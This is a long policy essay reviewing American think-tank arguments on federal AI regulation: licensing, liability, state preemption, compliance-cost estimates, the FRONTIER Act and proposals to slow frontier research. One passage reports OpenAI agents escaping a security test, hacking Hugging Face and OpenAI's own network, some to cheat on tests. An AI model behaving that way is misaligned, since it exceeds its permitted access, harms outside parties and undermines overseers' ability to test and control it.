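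A compute threshold is based on how much calculation goes into training a model, so it follows the technology more closely than a revenue threshold does. Most start-ups would pay nothing, since they rent models or train small ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model would pay the full amount, but its revenue would be a misleading measure of the burden. If the training run cost $500 million, the approval would add 1 per cent to that cost. Delay might hurt the start-up more than the fee, since it would have to keep paying its staff while it had nothing new to sell.

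Altman's proposal had a threshold, and the Center for AI Policy wanted a threshold and a fast exemption for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection software. Lyons does not discuss either. His objection applies more to the Blumenthal and Hawley framework, which would also cover facial recognition and other high-risk uses, where a small company might well need a licence. Thresholds are also hard to keep up to date, because developers can get the same abilities from less computing as training methods improve. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or leave capable models unlicensed.

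### Lawsuits and self-restraint

Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on the courts to punish those that fail. Each case would produce information about which designs and uses cause injury, and industry standards could develop from the results. Lyons (2025) argued in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that courts should apply the same law whether a person, a spreadsheet or an algorithm caused the injury.

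Courts have begun to do this. Jamison and Chelle (2026) report in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that a federal court let negligence claims go ahead against Character.AI over the Florida teenager's suicide. They like that case law adapts, but describe litigation as slow, expensive and a source of uncertainty. Even a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute calls litigation "anything but efficient".

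Lawsuits have a more basic weakness when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, as Shavell pointed out in 1984. If a firm worth $10 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected harm is $2 billion. The firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Society would benefit if the firm spent $500 million to remove the danger, but the threat of lawsuits would not be enough to make it do so. Lyons does not address this. The Center for AI Policy proposed making developers pay for damage above $100 million even when nobody could prove that they had been careless. This would make it easier for victims to win, but would not help them collect from a bankrupt company.

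Insurance could cover some of the gap, and Howell suggests it as a better approach than risk management. But private insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Howell's report also raised the possibility of a public insurance fund, perhaps an international one. Such a fund could compensate victims, but it would encourage care only if safer developers paid less. Setting those prices would require some of the estimates that Howell says nobody has.

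Lyons's main evidence for self-policing is Mythos. Anthropic found the problem itself and then, through Project Glasswing, gave a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences. This was responsible, but no law required it, and other companies did not have to do the same. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Hatheway objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. She also distrusted the White House plan, because the companies would help design it. She wanted independent institutes to test models and publish the results.

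Events at OpenAI over the next few months reflected less well on self-policing. In July, the company disclosed that one of its agents, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped from a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its longer report in August said that agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own network, some of them to cheat on tests, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Researchers then documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German coding forum. OpenAI had known about the edits but had not told the public. It explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

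OpenAI investigated, published many embarrassing details and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Lyons could fairly count that as self-policing. But the company also chose which incidents the public heard about, and his system of lawsuits depends on victims knowing who harmed them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

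The incidents are also weak evidence for FDA-style approval. The Hugging Face agent escaped during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late. The conditions in the Blumenthal and Hawley framework fit the problem better, because a company would have to maintain sound testing and report incidents to keep its licence. But Congress could require both without a licence.

### The executive order of June 2026

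The White House made early government access to AI models voluntary instead of adopting the FDA model. Trump postponed a first version of his executive order in late May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

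The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. As written, this meets Lyons and Pethokoukis's main objection. The scheme is narrow because the government's benchmark covers cyber capabilities and would not identify a model whose only unusual skill was in biology.

Six weeks later, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that it had become "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that when Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Fable, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable was available again by mid-July, with new limits on what it could do, after private talks with the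 White House. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed a new model, reportedly at the White House's request.

Londoño concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. His evidence does not quite support that, because Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing and had received assurances that the model was safe. If Anthropic's account is right, cooperating did not protect the company. The export controls also came from separate powers that the president had even without the June order. But the government kept a model off the market without publishing a standard for what made it dangerous or what would make it safe.

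Lyons compares formal approval with a market where companies decide when to release a model, but by July the leading companies did not have that freedom. Londoño still thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI, but he considers it better than what the White House was doing, because an agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to write a law that includes those protections and applies only to significant risks.

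## What do AEI scholars want from a federal AI law?

AEI's scholars want different things from Congress. Rinehart wants lawmakers to work out what compliance would cost. Howell wants them to focus as much on the industries that use AI as on the developers of frontier models. Hal Brands, who writes about foreign policy, is open to slowing the most advanced research if China does too. Pethokoukis attacks the people who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

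### The fight over state laws

Consumer groups and state officials opposed the bar the House passed in May 2025 on enforcing state AI laws. U.S. Congress (2025) lists the documents for a House hearing that month, which include statements against the bar from Consumer Reports and the privacy group EPIC, and letters from the National Association of Attorneys General and California's privacy regulator.

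Supporters of the bar on state AI laws said that differing state laws would slow American companies down in a race with China. The leader of a technology trade group, quoted in a Lawfare article, called the bar "important in the race against China", although the article rejects the idea that the United States must win such a race at all costs. The argument has some force against state laws on how companies build frontier models, but much less against laws on deepfakes or on software that screens job applicants, which would hardly affect who builds the best model.

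In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the bar to federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. She then abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision, and nearly every senator voted with her.

In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin counts some 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026 and notes that California and New York laws imposing transparency and safety duties on frontier AI developers took effect that year.

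In his December 2025 order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws, with exceptions for areas including child safety and state governments' own use of AI. In the framework that followed in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new regulator. Bailey had liked the same restraint in the Senate roadmap.

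Preemption is harder to reconcile with Lyons's approach, which relies on state injury law. Unless Congress expressly preserved negligence claims, companies would argue that lawsuits over badly designed models are a form of state regulation and therefore preempted.

### Rinehart's estimate of the cost

In the spring of 2025, before the House vote, Rinehart (2025) tried to estimate what AI rules cost the companies that must follow them. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* examines two California privacy rules and a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's AI executive order, which Trump had revoked that January. The article does not cover any bill in Congress, and Rinehart did not argue for or against preemption.

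One California rule requires companies to assess the risks when their handling of personal data could seriously threaten privacy. The other requires them to tell consumers when software will make an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job, and to let them opt out.

For the risk assessments, economists working for California talked to people in industry and settled on 120 hours of work per company in the first year. They priced each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the wages of an office assistant, a compliance officer and a lawyer. The cost for every company covered by California's privacy law is then:

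- 120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per company
- $6,768 × 52,326 companies = about $354 million

The economists did not know how many of those companies handled data in ways that would trigger the rule, so they calculated the cost if all of them did ($354 million), if half did ($177 million) and if a quarter did ($89 million), and used the average, $207 million. Rinehart disliked the averaging and preferred to assume that every company would have to comply. His complaint is partly fair, because averaging three guesses does not make any of them more likely. But the rule applies only where the risk to privacy is significant, so $354 million is the most it would cost at these hours and wages.

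A larger problem is that Rinehart's ten-year totals are about ten times too high. He estimated that the risk assessment rule would cost $4 billion to $7 billion. The state's economists expected it to cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which adds up to at most $765 million over ten years. Discounting, which converts future costs into their value today, can only lower that total.

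| Rule and assumption | Ten-year cost in the article | Ten-year cost from the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, state's average | $4 billion to $7 billion | $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion |
| Automated decisions, state's average | $18 billion to $28 billion | $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Risk assessments, every company complies | $8 billion to $12 billion | $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion |

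The last column uses Rinehart's discount rate of 2 per cent. He called his totals "eye popping", but much of their size comes from the extra factor of ten. The corrected costs are still substantial for California as a whole, though not for most of the companies. California's privacy law generally applies to businesses that have more than about $25 million in revenue or that trade heavily in personal data. For a company with $25 million in revenue, $6,768 is less than 0.03 per cent of that.

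Rinehart suspected that the official estimates were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the first year of risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. For the rule on automated decisions, ChatGPT's estimate of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the official range of 240 to 360. Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", which is true of the later years of the California rules but not of the first year.

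He did not compare the models' answers with what any company had spent, so those answers are a weak check on the official figures. His better evidence is a federal audit of 200 official paperwork estimates, which shows that such estimates are unreliable but err in both directions. One understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

The Commerce Department's proposal is the closest of the three to the federal bills of 2026 and by far the cheapest. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The department expected at most 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on this. Even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, the total would be about $503,000 a year. Claude's higher estimate of 1,140 hours per company would raise that to $1.7 million.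 Independent audits would cost more than quarterly reports, but only a few very rich companies would pay for them. Rinehart's figures are therefore a better argument against broad rules for tens of thousands of businesses than against a law on frontier developers.

Rinehart (2025) also criticized a later California bill, AB 1018, as too broad. The bill would have regulated automated systems that make consequential decisions. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, he argued that the bill's definitions would cover almost any computation a business relies on. California's State Water Board had warned that they might cover Excel workbooks. He also objected to the assumption that requiring human oversight always leads to better decisions, regardless of cost.

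Business lobbyists use similar figures to argue for preemption. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules will cost small businesses in the state nearly $16,000 a year, and that a coffee shop owner will hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. This is a poor example because few coffee shops are big enough or trade in enough personal data to be covered by California's privacy law. A software company with customers in twenty states has a better case, especially if each state requires a different assessment. If the states accepted the same assessment, much of the extra cost would disappear without preemption.

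### The Great American AI Act

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, aimed mainly at frontier developers, would require them to disclose how they manage serious risks and to undergo independent audits. It also provides for a federal centre to test models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would happen twice a year and named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies affected. In return, for three years, states could not enforce laws aimed at model development.

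It may be hard to tell which state laws regulate development. The Illinois law against AI therapy restricts a use, so the bar should not affect it. A law requiring developers to test a hiring model for racial bias before selling it would be harder to classify, because it concerns both how a company builds the model and how employers use it. The wording of the bar would determine how much consumer protection the states lost.

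According to Ripon Advance, Obernolte presented the draft as a way to promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks under one federal framework. Trahan said it responded to growing concern about AI without policies that might hold back innovation. Their argument is strongest for duties that states already impose. If California and New York both require a developer to publish a safety plan, a single federal plan could give the public the same information with less paperwork. It would also protect people in the other 48 states.

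Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws, Tech Times reported, while a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Three years is a long time for this technology. Senators had only just heard Altman's proposal for licences three years before the draft came out. If the federal duties proved too weak, states could not fill the gap until 2029 at the earliest, and Congress might take even longer to agree on a change.

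The sponsors published the text as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. In July they put its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill had not become law by early December.

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. The act would add an emergency power to shut models down and give enforcement to a new under secretary of commerce, chosen by the commerce secretary. It would leave out the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute that Bailey had wanted to fund, so the government's experts in testing models would have no formal part in enforcing the law.

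The shutdown power goes further than the report card Pethokoukis prefers. Companies could still release a model without asking first, so it is not a licence. Its effect would depend largely on how the bill defines an emergency. A clear definition could leave companies better protected than Anthropic was when export controls forced its models off the market.

### Developers and the industries that use their models

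In December, Howell (2026) argued in her most recent post, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, that managing risks in every industry that uses AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. AI applications are already widely used, and they bring weaknesses as well as opportunities. She thinks developers cannot manage all these risks alone and that nobody should expect them to.

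This extends her earlier case for rules about particular uses. Suppose a bank connects an AI agent to its payment system and lets it move any amount of money without a second approval. The developer may have tested the model well, but it did not choose the bank's limits and may never learn what they are. A bank regulator could require a person to approve large transfers, whichever model the bank used, and no audit of the developer would have the same effect.

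Rules for particular industries would miss some dangers. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test that no sectoral regulator was responsible for. Howell's position allows for this, because she treats the risks of frontier models and the risks of AI's use in particular industries as equally important. On that view, the FRONTIER Act deals with only the first kind of risk, and banks and hospitals would still need their own rules.

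A third possibility is for a frontier AI law to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses, as a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends. American law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way, because their products change quickly and a rule written for one product soon goes out of date. Under such a law, an agent's escape during a test would fall under the regulator's authority even if the company never released the agent. The proposal is not meant to be the only way to regulate AI. It would do little about the bank's payment limits, so it complements Howell's argument more than it competes with it.

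The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since the duties it imposes depend on the developer's size. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, said it focused on only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance. That would spare most start-ups the costs that worry Lyons and Rinehart.

### Whether to slow down

In September 2026, heads of leading AI companies asked the government to make a slowdown binding on everyone, which Congress's bills did not do. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to "pace the frontier" on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Parekh wrote that the US and Chinese governments had both declined the proposal.

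Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its top speed, for example by limiting the computing power that companies use for research, while people keep using existing models. The main fear behind the proposal is that AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress until people lose control of it.

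In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published on 16 September, AEI senior fellow Brands argued that if the United States considers pausing or slowing frontier AI development, it must also make a serious effort to get China to show similar restraint.

An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies make twelve months of progress to the Americans' six, which erases the lead. If both sides work at half speed, the Americans stay ahead. The example assumes that Chinese companies do not depend on copying American models; if they do, an American slowdown would slow them too.

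Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, thinks the United States could spare a few months. He argues that its real advantage is its computing power, which is about nine times China's. Even if Chinese models became as good, American companies could run many more copies of their own. But this advantage depends on the supply of chips, which Brands had worried about a year earlier. *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands, 2025) called the American lead "perilous", partly because Trump was dismantling policies that might hold China back. *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, also by Brands, added that even Chinese companies admitted that American export controls had slowed them. A slowdown at home would be hard to combine with freer sales of advanced chips to China.

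It is uncertain whether China would agree. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that Chinese officials pushed back, while Chinese technology and policy experts were sceptical but did not reject the idea outright, much like the reaction in the United States. That leaves room for talks but falls short of the restraint that Brands wants.

On 25 September, in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) told AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies instead of "kicking the regulatory can down the road to the politicians". Her advice has some merit, because Amodei and Altman decide how much computing power their companies put into research and know more about their unreleased models than any senator does. It is also compatible with her December post, because developers control the speed of their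 own research but not how a bank uses the results.

A company that slows down alone, however, may lose customers and staff to those that do not. Each company might want all of them to slow down, yet keep going at full speed because it cannot trust the others. A private agreement to limit research could also expose them to a lawsuit under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Both problems give the companies an honest reason to ask for a law, although they might also hope to write it in their own favour. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler takes the opposite view to Howell's and wants to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

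On 21 September, Pethokoukis (2026) attacked a different proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*. He would normally count members of the abundance movement as allies, because they want government to make it easier to build homes, power stations and other things people need. He blamed the calls for a ban on people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy. That may be true of some of them, but their dislike of disruption has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be safe. It is also an unlikely explanation for the calls to slow down, since several came from people who had made fortunes from this kind of disruption.

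Brands and Pethokoukis disagree less about China than their titles suggest. Pethokoukis's 15 September piece is called "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Brands also wants to stay ahead, but he thinks the United States can do so at a slower pace under certain conditions. Someone could accept that and still oppose a permanent ban. The factual question dividing supporters and opponents of pacing is how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, which depends heavily on chips and on what China does.

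Brands and Howell disagree more sharply about what government can usefully do. Howell wants company leaders to deal with the problem themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot meet Brands's condition on their own, because they cannot negotiate for the United States or control chip exports. To write a law on Brands's terms, Congress would have to tie any limit on American research to evidence of restraint in China and specify what would happen if that restraint ended. A law on Howell's terms would leave the pace of research to the companies and focus on how banks, hospitals and other businesses use the models.
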